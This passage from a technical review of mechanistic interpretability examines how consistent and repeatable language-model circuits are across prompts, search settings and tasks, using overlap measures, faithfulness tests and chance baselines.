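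| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both because it combines edges from the two. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. Good faithfulness is therefore no evidence that a circuit represents one mechanism.

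Rai and colleagues then asked whether ordinary tasks are mixtures too. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the complexity or the subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Over three models they compared 136 pairs of variants:

- In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant.
- In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did.
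- In 7 pairs, neither did.

Only the 7 failures in both directions are strong evidence of different mechanisms. Where transfer works one way, one circuit may contain the other. In Llama, for example, a circuit for sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but the circuit for sums of two did not handle sums of three. Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. Failures within entity binding can still be large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

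One proposed remedy is to group the prompts first and run a separate search on each group. In the version tested, each prompt is described by its edge scores, which are compressed to 20 numbers and grouped with a standard clustering algorithm. When the data mixed different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. Clustering also separated the variants in all 7 pairs where neither circuit transferred, although in this test the number of clusters was set in advance. The resulting circuits worked on clearly different variants in 4 of the 7 pairs, compared with 2 for random splits. For the other pairs, clustering was not reliably better than splitting the prompts at random. The method seems to detect large differences but miss subtle ones.

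### The same heads at different strengths

Prompts can also differ in how strongly they activate the same units. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that describe a task in plain language with prompts that list solved examples. Models often do much better with one than with the other. Across 17 tasks, the study found attention heads whose output, when converted into vocabulary scores, favours words that describe the task, which might include "capital" when the task is naming capitals. Both kinds of prompt activate these *lexical task heads*, which then trigger the heads that retrieve the answer.

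In causal experiments, the heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so other mechanisms may also contribute on some tasks. When prompts gave different results, how strongly the heads activated helped to explain the difference. Some failures occurred because the prompt also activated the representation of a competing task, which diluted the correct one.

Reuse can understate consistency because a top-K% circuit either contains a unit or doesn't. If a head is strongly active on one prompt and weakly active on another, it may pass the cut-off only on the first. The two circuits will then look different even though the model used the same mechanism on both prompts. Comparing the scores as well as the lists of selected units would reveal such cases.

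### Prompts the model gets wrong

A model answers some of a task's prompts incorrectly, and those answers may depend on units that rarely matter for other prompts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, checked whether circuits reproduce a model's errors as well as its correct answers. On IOI, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. The researchers tested the 26 heads identified by Wang and colleagues, along with circuits from three automatic methods, on these prompts and on a sample that the model answered correctly. In each test, they set everything outside the circuit to average values.

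The circuits made the same choice as the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. A circuit that always picked the correct name would score 100% and 0%. Because errors make up less than 1% of the data, this failure barely changes an average over all prompts.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for what the 26-head circuit lacked. They added 63 attention-head outputs, each at a specific position in the sentence, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts. It reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. The best random addition of the same kind reproduced 41.3% of the errors. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object being given, which should not affect who receives it. When the researchers replaced that information with what the heads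 would have taken from the word "snack", the circuit returned to the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts where the additions had reproduced an error.

These heads show that a real part of the computation can look like noise. A head that mattered only on the prompts GPT-2 gets wrong would appear in under 1% of per-example circuits, far below any threshold in use.

Models tend to err when two answers have nearly equal scores, and almost any disturbance can then change the choice. A circuit can therefore disagree with the model more often on errors even if those errors have no separate mechanism. On ARC Challenge, a Llama circuit with 2% of the edges agreed with the model on 80.0% of its correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. Among correct answers with scores about as close as those of the errors, agreement was only 46.7%, lower than on the errors. On IOI, agreement was still lower on errors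 after the same adjustment.

Models make errors much more often on Li and Subramani's data than GPT-2 does on IOI prompts. Gemma 2 2B answers only 57% of their ARC Challenge prompts correctly, so about four in ten of its per-example circuits come from prompts it gets wrong. On those prompts, the search scores units by their effect on a correct answer that the model did not give. Mixing these circuits with those from correctly answered prompts may lower neuron Reuse on ARC Challenge, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of low Reuse. Qwen3-4B answers 94% of ARC Easy prompts correctly, yet only about 460 neurons recur on half of those prompts, compared with the 35,020 neurons in a per-example circuit.

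## Repeating the search with new data, settings or methods

The consistency scores so far compare prompts within a single search. Repeating the search for the same task and model with new prompts, other settings or a different scoring method usually gives a different list of units or edges. Many of these differences barely change what the circuit does, so a different list is weak evidence of a different mechanism.

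### New prompts for the same task

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as a statistical estimate. A new sample of prompts shifts the average scores, so edges near the cut-off enter or leave the circuit.

How much this matters depends on how much the scores vary between prompts. Using real patching on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With EAP scores, it often exceeded the mean. So some of the variation comes from the model, and EAP, the faster scoring method, adds more.

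They then ran EAP-IG many times on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Some runs used *bootstrap* samples, which draw prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. Other runs used newly generated datasets or paraphrased prompts. The table gives the mean Jaccard index between pairs of circuits for IOI and for Greater-Than, where the model must complete a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1345 to the year 13" with a later year.

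| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

Bootstrap circuits overlap least, which is surprising because redrawing the same prompts is a milder change than rewriting them. The low overlap may partly come from searches that never found a working circuit. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. High overlap can also be misleading. Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small had a perfect bootstrap score of 1.00, but the search returned only one edge.

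Li and Subramani's task circuits should be less sensitive to a new sample, because they depend on how often each unit is selected over 1,000 prompts. If the prompts are independent, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for a unit selected about half the time. A component that appears in 90% of per-example circuits would almost certainly pass the 50% threshold again, but a neuron that appears in 51% might not.

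### Less noisy scores

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, tried to make circuits more repeatable by improving the edge scores. Their method, CEAP, uses conductance instead of the averaged gradients of EAP-IG.

An invented example shows why this can change the ranking. Suppose the input moves gradually from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and two edges contribute separately to the output:

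- Edge A's activation rises from 0 to 2 over the first three-quarters of the path, then from 2 to 4 over the last quarter. Above 2, it has no further effect on the output.
- Edge B's activation rises evenly from 0 to 2.5, and the output rises by the same amount.

The true effects are 2 for A and 2.5 for B. EAP-IG multiplies A's total change of 4 by its average gradient of 0.75 and gets 3, so it wrongly ranks A above B. Conductance gives no weight to the second half of A's change, where the gradient is zero, so its scores match the true effects.

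Wu and colleagues prove that when the effects of edges simply add up, conductance always ranks the edges correctly, while integrated gradients sometimes ranks them incorrectly. Effects in a real transformer also interact, so the proof does not guarantee that conductance ranks edges correctly there.

To test CEAP, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts without replacement from about 10,000 prompts per task. They extracted a circuit from each sample and computed the Jaccard index for all six pairs. Across two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, CEAP circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG circuits and were about equally faithful. Both methods used 200 steps along the path, far more than the five in Li and Subramani's study, so coarse steps are unlikely to explain the difference.

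### The mix of prompt templates

CEAP reduces variation between samples but not between templates. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges between groups.

One possible reason is that templates vary in where they place the noun that differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. In some templates it is the last word, so the model can use its grammatical number immediately, but in others more words follow and attention heads have to carry the number forward.

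Whatever the reason, the proportions of the templates in a sample affect which circuit the search finds. If one sample is mostly from the first group and another mostly from the second, a pooled search could return different circuits even with perfectly accurate scores. Wu and colleagues therefore ran their resampling tests separately for each template.

They also checked whether *sparse* models, trained to have few non-zero weights, use one circuit for all templates. Overlap between templates rose with sparsity, but so did overlap between different tasks. The sparser models may have reused more of their parts across tasks, which would make their circuits less specific.

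### Other settings on the same data

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and tried seven configurations of EAP and related methods on Llama-3.2-1B Instruct. The configurations differed in how they estimated scores, whether they combined scores across prompts by sum or median, and whether they replaced activations with corrupted values or averages. The lowest Jaccard index between any of the seven circuits and their median circuit was 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on IOI.

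These values are so low partly because the circuits are tiny. Judging by their sizes, the 0.086 comes from circuits of 10 and 28 edges with three in common, and the 0.071 from circuits of nine and six edges with one in common. A second shared edge would have roughly doubled the IOI score. All seven IOI circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well two working circuits would agree. On subject-verb agreement, no configuration scored below 0.53.

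In a larger experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied several of these choices at once and collected 330 circuits for Greater-Than. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and 94 of those appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. The most common edge, from the MLP block of layer 10 to the output, appeared in 92%. The searches therefore kept selecting edges from the same small part of the model, although few edges appeared in nearly every circuit.

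### EAP-IG and RelP

Li and Subramani compared their two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, on the same tasks and models. The Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two methods rank the units, was only 0.36. The resulting circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Two circuits of equal size with these indices would share about 37% of their components or 28% of their neurons.

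The EAP-IG component circuits of two different tasks share about 72% of their components (a Jaccard index of 0.56). This is more overlap than between circuits found for the same task with different scoring methods, so the choice of scoring method affects a component-level circuit more than the choice of task does.

Because EAP-IG and RelP disagree, claims about a single addition circuit are hard to defend. Each method identifies the set of components that it ranks highest on addition prompts. The two methods estimate somewhat different effects, so their disagreement does not prove either one wrong. But if only one method includes a head in the circuit, researchers need separate evidence of the head's role, such as direct patching.

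Reuse is high for components and low for neurons with both methods, so the contrast does not depend on the method. Two researchers using different methods could therefore agree that component-level circuits are consistent but disagree about which components they contain.

### Different edges, same computation

When two searches return different circuits, the model may have two mechanisms, or the circuits may be two descriptions of the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish these cases. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The correct next word is the target. The words come from one of four bands, based on how often they occur in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. The rule is always the same, so there is no obvious reason for the model to use a different mechanism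 in each band.

The researchers searched for circuits with ACDC, which removes an edge if doing so hardly changes the model's output. They generated three datasets for each of the five conditions and ran the search on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

| Model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Benefit on other bands, relative to own band |
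|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

Circuits from different bands overlap slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the gap is statistically reliable in all five models. But most of the variation also occurs between searches within one band, so someone with only one circuit per band could easily attribute that variation to the model treating rare words differently.

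The last column comes from a test of what the differing edges do. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with a *universal core* of edges found in all five conditions, added the edges found in only one condition, and measured how much accuracy rose on each kind of prompt. The added edges helped almost as much with other kinds of prompt as with their own, whereas edges specialized for rare words, for example, should help mainly with rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the edges' own band and by 0.733 elsewhere. Only 1–2% of these edges appeared in all three searches for their band, which suggests that the model has many interchangeable routes and that each search keeps a different selection.

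The universal core alone reached 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Including every edge found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in all models above 70 million parameters. Requiring edges to appear in all five conditions therefore excludes parts the circuit needs, because different searches can keep different routes for the same step.

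However, circuits did not transfer equally well in both directions. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others. Their explanation is plausible, but the circuits are still not freely interchangeable, even if the full model uses one mechanism.

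A test that does not use the circuits gives stronger evidence for a single mechanism. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position of one prompt with that from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the second prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

### Whether the tests would notice two mechanisms

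A failure to find different mechanisms is weak evidence that none exist if the tests could not have detected them. To check their tests, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The model had to copy a word from the prompt after one cue, and ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table after another. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while removing MLP blocks did the reverse.

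The researchers then ran the same circuit search on those six models. Circuits from repeated searches for one rule had a mean Jaccard index of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits from searches for different rules. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the tests can detect two mechanisms when they are as separate as these, although a pretrained model might combine mechanisms in subtler ways.

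Results on a second task, subject-verb agreement, support the main result. Condition-specific edges helped 94–99% as much on other bands as on their own. Only Pythia-410M showed a statistically reliable advantage on a circuit's own band, of about two percentage points. The evidence still covers only one model family and two simple tasks.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Whether a circuit appears to work also depends on which connections, or edges, the test keeps. Suppose a search selects the edge from head A to head B, but not the edges from A to head C or to the output. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the edge from A to B. *Source-level* evaluation keeps all of A's outgoing edges because at least one of them is in the circuit.

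Source-level evaluation can make an incomplete circuit look good. Bayat Makou and colleagues evaluated the universal core at both edge level and source level. Its accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62 at edge level, and between 0.51 and 0.99 at source level. The difference was smallest in Pythia-70M, at 0.22, and largest in Pythia-1.4B, at 0.85. In Pythia-1.4B, the largest model, nearly all the apparent success came from connections that the search had not selected.

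Li and Subramani's circuits have no selected edges, so they cannot be evaluated at the edge level. The ablations can show that a set of heads and MLP blocks matters, but not which connections between them matter.

### Two working circuits with little in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for different circuits. They looked for *sheaves*, circuits that can do a task even when all edges outside the circuit are set to zero. After finding one sheaf, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges.

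For IOI in GPT-2, this produced two sheaves of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on every test prompt. They shared only 96 edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.041, about twice what a random choice would give. Chen and colleagues repeated the process until they had 20 sheaves, and the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a sheaf with only three edges, and the search could still find good sheaves after excluding any one of the three.

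Chen and colleagues conclude that models normally contain many mechanisms for one task, and that a search finds one of them. The first claim is less secure than the second. When they removed the first sheaf and kept everything else, the model preferred the correct name only 46% of the time, which is about chance, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 missing edges were essential to the second sheaf, or the rest of the model interfered with it. The second sheaf can do the task on its own, but this does not show that the intact model uses it as a separate mechanism.

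### Comparing the designs

Bayat Makou and colleagues infer one mechanism from circuits that differ, while Chen and colleagues infer many mechanisms. Wu and colleagues conclude that models use different circuits for different templates. Differences in study design explain much of the disagreement.

| Experiment | What changed between searches | Jaccard index between circuits | Evidence about function |
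|---|---|---|---|
| Bayat Makou and colleagues, copying | How common the words were | 0.37–0.76 | Edges from one band helped almost as much on others |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues, two-rule task | The rule the model had to follow | 0.21 | Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other |
| Wu and colleagues, agreement | The sentence template | Almost 0 between the two groups | In one case, patching with another prompt's circuit had the opposite of the intended effect |
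| Chen and colleagues, IOI | A penalty for reusing edges | 0.04 | Both circuits preferred the correct name every time |

No overlap score separates the cases with one mechanism from those with two. Circuits for different rules had an overlap index of 0.21, while two circuits that did the same task perfectly had one of 0.04. Functional tests are therefore essential, but they differ in what they can establish. Chen and colleagues show that both sheaves reach the right answer, but two different algorithms could do that too. The swaps between frequency bands come closer to testing the mechanism, because they show that later layers can use either band's internal state in the same way.

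The copying experiment tests whether the model processes two kinds of input differently, while the search for sheaves tests whether another part of the model could do the task alone. A model can have one normal mechanism and still contain many subgraphs that can imitate it. Changing the template is a stronger test than changing word frequency, because it can alter the steps the model has to take. Rai and colleagues' tests of task variants, in which some circuits failed in both directions, also suggest that some of these differences are real.

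### A procedure for repeat extraction

A researcher can separate unstable searches from real differences as follows:

1. Write down the units, the scoring method and its number of steps, the corrupted prompts, the way of combining scores, and the circuit size. Keep these fixed through step 6.
2. Sort the prompts by template and set some aside for testing. Search each template separately, or use the same proportions of templates in every sample.
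3. Draw at least three fresh samples of equal size and extract a circuit from each. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. If there are too few prompts for separate samples, use at least 100 bootstrap samples.
4. Compute the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. Report the mean, the range and the circuit sizes. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean of 0.8 under bootstrap resampling as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. None of the bootstrap results in the first table above reaches it.
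5. Test every circuit on the prompts set aside. If the search selected edges, keep only those edges. Average the effects over prompts before computing faithfulness, because the ratio can explode on prompts where the full model's own effect is close to zero.
6. Build a majority circuit from the units or edges that appear in more than half of the extractions, and test it in the same way. In the copying experiment, combining searches by majority vote raised accuracy by about five percentage points.
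7. Change one choice at a time, starting with the scoring method, and repeat steps 3 to 6. Report which units remain.
8. To claim that two conditions use different mechanisms, first check that circuits from different conditions overlap less than repeated extractions from the same condition. Then test each circuit on the other condition's prompts.

The compute required depends on the search method. Finding the 75 ACDC circuits for the copying task took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten per circuit, whereas attribution methods need only a few passes per prompt.

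Suppose five extractions for addition have a mean Jaccard index of 0.5, and each circuit retains about 90% of the model's accuracy on the test prompts. The researcher can say that the search reliably finds a circuit for addition, though its units vary between extractions, and can list the units in the majority circuit as the most repeatable. If RelP then selects mostly different units, the list depends on the method as well as the model, and the researcher should name the method with it.

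## Measuring overlap between the circuits of different tasks

Repeated searches for one task can return different units that perform the same function. Circuits for different tasks can also share many units and still do different things. Researchers nevertheless often cite overlap as evidence that a model reuses its parts across tasks. The amount of overlap they find depends on the measure, the size of the circuits and the kind of units in them.

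### The measures on one invented pair

Suppose a model has one circuit for naming a country's capital and another for naming its currency. The capitals circuit consists of units 1, 2, 3 and 4. The currency circuit consists of units 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | Shared units divided by units in either circuit: 3/9 | 0.33 |
| Recall of the capitals circuit | Share of its units that are also in the currency circuit: 3/4 | 0.75 |
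| Recall of the currency circuit | Share of its units that are also in the capitals circuit: 3/8 | 0.38 |
| Jaccard index of the edges | Shared edges divided by edges in either circuit | 0 |

The Jaccard index gives one number for the pair, but it can't exceed the size of the smaller circuit divided by the size of the larger one. Here the limit is 4/8, so even if the currency circuit contained every unit of the capitals circuit, the index would be only 0.5. Recall avoids this limit, but its value depends on which circuit is used as the reference.

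The two circuits have no edges in common because they connect their shared units differently. The capitals circuit is a chain from unit 1 to 2 to 3 to 4. In the currency circuit, unit 1 sends its output straight to unit 3, and unit 2 only to unit 5. Comparing only the nodes would not show this difference.

*Cross-task faithfulness* measures what a circuit does rather than what it contains. The researcher runs one task's circuit on the other task's prompts, as Rai and colleagues did with addition and entity binding. If the full model scores 4 on clean currency prompts and −4 on corrupted ones, and the capitals circuit scores −2, the circuit recovers 2 points of the 8-point gap between the full model's two scores. Its faithfulness on the currency task is therefore 0.25. The result can differ in the other direction, so the currency circuit could still score 0.9 on the capitals task.

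### Why overlap does not show shared function

Hanna and colleagues found that the EAP and EAP-IG circuits they tested both had high node overlap with reference circuits from real patching, but that the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful. They conclude that measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness.

A circuit can overlap almost entirely with a working circuit and still fail, because the Jaccard index counts every unit equally, however much the behaviour depends on it. If the working circuit is a chain of 20 units, a second circuit made of 19 of them has a Jaccard index of 0.95 but can't pass information from one end of the chain to the other.

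A shared unit may also serve different purposes in different tasks. A head that copies whatever it attends to can output a name in one task and a colour in another, while other units determine where it attends. Low overlap does not prove that circuits function differently either, since the copying circuits had different edges but the same effect.

### How much overlap chance would produce

Suppose two circuits are random selections that each contain a fraction K of a model's units. On average they share K² of all units and together cover 2K − K², so their Jaccard index is about

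K² / (2K − K²) = K / (2 − K)

If two circuits each contain a random fraction K of a model's components or neurons, their expected intersection over union is about K/(2 − K). This is about 0.05 for K = 10% and 0.18 for K = 30%, so larger circuits overlap more even if they are unrelated.

The formula assumes that every unit is equally likely to enter a circuit, which is badly wrong for the components of Gemma 2 2B. With EAP-IG and K = 10%, its circuits consist almost entirely of MLP blocks, of which the model has only 26. Two random selections of 23 blocks would share 23 × 23/26, or about 20.3, on average, for a Jaccard index of about 0.79. Li and Subramani do not report this chance level, which is calculated here from the circuit sizes in their tables. A fair random baseline has to draw as many heads and as many MLP blocks as the real circuits contain.

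Neurons are all of one type, but their overlap also needs a baseline. In Gemma 2 2B, the Addition circuit contains about 851 neurons, and the circuits of the other five tasks contain 2,438 on average. Two random sets of these sizes, drawn from the model's 239,616 neurons, would share about nine:

851 × 2,438 / 239,616 ≈ 8.7

The circuits for two different tasks share 25 neurons on average. This is nearly three times what chance predicts, though the Jaccard index is only 0.008. The comparison with chance is a new calculation from the published tables. Its baseline ignores which layers the neurons are in, so some of the excess may come from both circuits drawing on the same layers.

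### Shared heads in GPT-2 Medium

Circuit researchers first saw overlap between tasks as encouraging, because critics had worried that every task had its own circuit, which would make a complete list of circuits no easier to understand than the model. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tested this worry by comparing IOI with a task called Colored Objects. A Colored Objects prompt starts with one solved example, then might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and ask for the colour of the pencil.

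They used GPT-2 Medium, because GPT-2 small does poorly on Colored Objects. Their method was *path patching*, which patches a head's output but lets the change reach only chosen later units. For IOI, they found the same stages as Wang and colleagues had in GPT-2 small, and the circuit for Colored Objects has similar ones:

1. Early heads detect a repeated word: the name in IOI, the object in Colored Objects.
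2. Middle heads carry a signal to the end of the prompt. In IOI, *inhibition heads* signal which name to avoid, while in Colored Objects, *content gatherer heads* signal which object the question is about.
3. *Mover heads* copy one of the candidate words to the output.

The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads and share 25 of them, so the Jaccard index is 0.78. The IOI circuit's other four heads were three inhibition heads and a *negative mover head*, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to. The Colored Objects circuit's other three were content gatherer heads.

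Merullo and colleagues then used the IOI circuit to correct the model's mistakes. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active on this task but attended to all three colours. Forcing these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7% and caused no new mistakes.

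The researchers directed the heads' attention to the wrong colours, which makes the size of the gain less impressive. Redirecting the negative mover head alone raised accuracy to 78.1%, as expected of a head that suppresses whatever it attends to. Redirecting the inhibition heads alone gives better evidence, because the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours and accuracy rose to 81.5%. These two groups of heads interact in the same way in IOI, a similarity that an overlap score could not show.

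As a check, Merullo and colleagues traced circuits for two less similar tasks, with much lower overlap:

- **Greater-Than** had 18 components, of which three were also in the IOI circuit and four were in the Colored Objects circuit.
- **World Capitals**, where the model completes sentences such as "The capital of France is", had 16 components. Four of them were in both earlier circuits.

However, the Greater-Than and World Capitals circuits each include nine MLP blocks, which could not have matched because the searches for IOI and Colored Objects considered only heads. The IOI circuit contains three of the nine heads in the Greater-Than circuit and four of the seven in the World Capitals circuit. Similar tasks still share more of their circuits than dissimilar tasks do, but the difference is smaller than the overall percentages suggest.

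The result also weakened in larger models. In a preliminary comparison of the ten heads with the greatest direct effect on the output for each task, IOI and Colored Objects shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even so, four of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL acted as mover heads on both tasks, and a fifth acted as a negative mover head on both. A larger model may have several heads that can do the same job, so two tasks could use the same method with different heads.

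Li and Subramani cite another example of reuse between related tasks. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2024) found that related sequence continuation tasks rely on a shared sub-circuit.

### When overlap and transfer disagree

In Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, the tasks are simple enough for a reader to see which steps they have in common. The researchers trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to edit strings of symbols, then found a circuit for each of ten operations. Six of the operations change a single string:

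- **Copy** returns the string unchanged.
- **Echo** adds a second copy of the last symbol.
- **Repeat** returns the whole string twice.
- **Reverse** puts the symbols in the opposite order.
- **Swap** exchanges the first and last symbols.
- **Shift** moves the first symbol to the end.

To find a circuit, the researchers trained a mask that keeps as few units as possible while preserving the model's output. Each unit was a single coordinate of an attention or MLP module's output. They set the units outside the circuit to average values and measured how often the circuit produced the exact string.

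| Pair | Jaccard index | First circuit on the second task | Second circuit on the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and copy | 0.27 | 90% | 0% |
| Echo and copy | 0.39 | 83% | 0% |
| Swap and reverse | 0.42 | 27% | 1% |
| Swap and shift | 0.38 | 7% | 0% |
| Reverse and shift | 0.36 | 0% | 0% |

The swap and reverse circuits have the highest overlap in the table but transfer poorly. The repeat circuit overlaps least with the copy circuit, containing only 42% of its units, yet it copies 90% of strings correctly. None of the other nine circuits contains more than 57% of the copy circuit, although Mondorf and colleagues describe it as largely embedded in them.

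Transfer also depends on what the tasks require. The repeat circuit can produce a single copy, but the copy circuit cannot detect that it should start again. When transfer works in only one direction, one task may include the other, so the two directions need separate tests.

A good cross-task score can also come from parts of the answer that are the same for both tasks. Swap leaves every symbol except the first and last in place, so a circuit that copies the string gets most of the output right. On a scale where 1 means a circuit fully matches the model, the copy circuit scored 0.64 on swap over the whole output, but only 0.01 at the positions where the two tasks' correct answers differ. Researchers should therefore score transfer at those positions.

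Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits. On the echo task, the repeat circuit had an accuracy of 6% and the reverse circuit 0%, but a circuit with the units of both reached 78%. This suggests that the parts can work together in new combinations, although the combined circuit was worse at repeat than the repeat circuit alone. The evidence comes from one small model that learned only string editing, on tasks designed to build on each other.

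### The effect of the selection threshold

The answer can also change with how strictly the researcher defines the circuit. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, looked for attention heads in Gemma-9B that separate correct from incorrect examples of three kinds:

- **Grammar**, such as "that actress" and "that actresses"
- **Arithmetic**, such as a sum with the right or wrong result
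- **Word problems**, such as a short story about apples with the right or wrong number left over

They ran their search 20 times per task and compared the circuits at three thresholds, with stricter thresholds keeping fewer heads. At the 50% threshold, which includes many weaker heads, the circuits for grammar and arithmetic overlapped by about 20%, the most of any pair. At 75%, their overlap fell to about 9%, and the circuits for arithmetic and word problems overlapped by about 10%. At 95%, the circuits for different tasks overlapped little.

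Chowdhary and colleagues conclude that grammar and arithmetic share many weak heads, that arithmetic and word problems share stronger ones, and that each task has its own "super-heads". The evidence for this pattern is thin. The change in ranking at the 75% threshold depends on a difference of about one percentage point in a single model. Overlap should also fall as the threshold rises, because smaller circuits overlap less by chance. A fair comparison needs a separate chance level for each threshold.

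In Li and Subramani's component-level circuits, the threshold's effect on overlap depends on the scoring method. With RelP, the mean Jaccard index between tasks falls from about 0.38 when a component must appear on half the prompts to nearly zero when it must appear on all of them. With EAP-IG, overlap changes much less in most models. An overlap score is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold and scoring method.

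### Overlap across six tasks and five models

Li and Subramani's tasks include unrelated pairs, so their results better test whether overlap means that tasks are similar. The table gives the approximate mean Jaccard index between the component-level circuits of different tasks, at K = 10% and P = 50%. The chance levels are for random circuits with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. All values were calculated for this report from the paper's mean circuit sizes and compositions, so they may differ slightly from averages over individual pairs.

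| Model | EAP-IG | Chance for EAP-IG | RelP | Chance for RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The chance level for Gemma 2 2B is 0.64 instead of 0.79 because its circuits contain about 22 MLP blocks on average, not 23, and some also contain a few heads.

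With EAP-IG, the two Gemma models have by far the highest overlap, but it is only slightly above chance, and most of it comes from the method's tendency to select MLP blocks. In the Llama and Qwen models, overlap is about twice the chance level, so the circuits share particular components. RelP selects fewer MLP blocks in Gemma, and its overlap there is lower but almost four times the chance level, which is stronger evidence of reuse than Gemma's higher overlap with EAP-IG.

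Circuits overlap more when the tasks are more similar, to some extent. ARC Easy and ARC Challenge have component-level indices of 0.76 to 0.96. With RelP, CopyColors MCQA overlaps with the ARC tasks by 0.46 to 0.86. Some of this overlap may come from the reordered answer options in their corrupted prompts.

Similarity between tasks can't explain all of the overlap, though. In the Gemma 2 models, the circuits EAP-IG finds for any two tasks have an overlap index of at least 0.62. The circuits for Boolean Logic and IOI are identical, even though evaluating a logical expression and choosing a name have no obvious method in common.

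Neuron-level circuits for most pairs of tasks have near-zero overlap. The two ARC tasks overlap by 0.35 to 0.56, but no other pair exceeds 0.19 in any model. Li and Subramani take this low overlap as the reason neuron-level circuits are task-specific.

The Jaccard index makes the circuits look more separate than they are, because they differ so much in size. With EAP-IG in Gemma 2 2B, the ARC Challenge circuit has about 173 neurons and the CopyColors circuit has about 6,870. Their index would be below 0.03 even if every ARC Challenge neuron were also in the CopyColors circuit.

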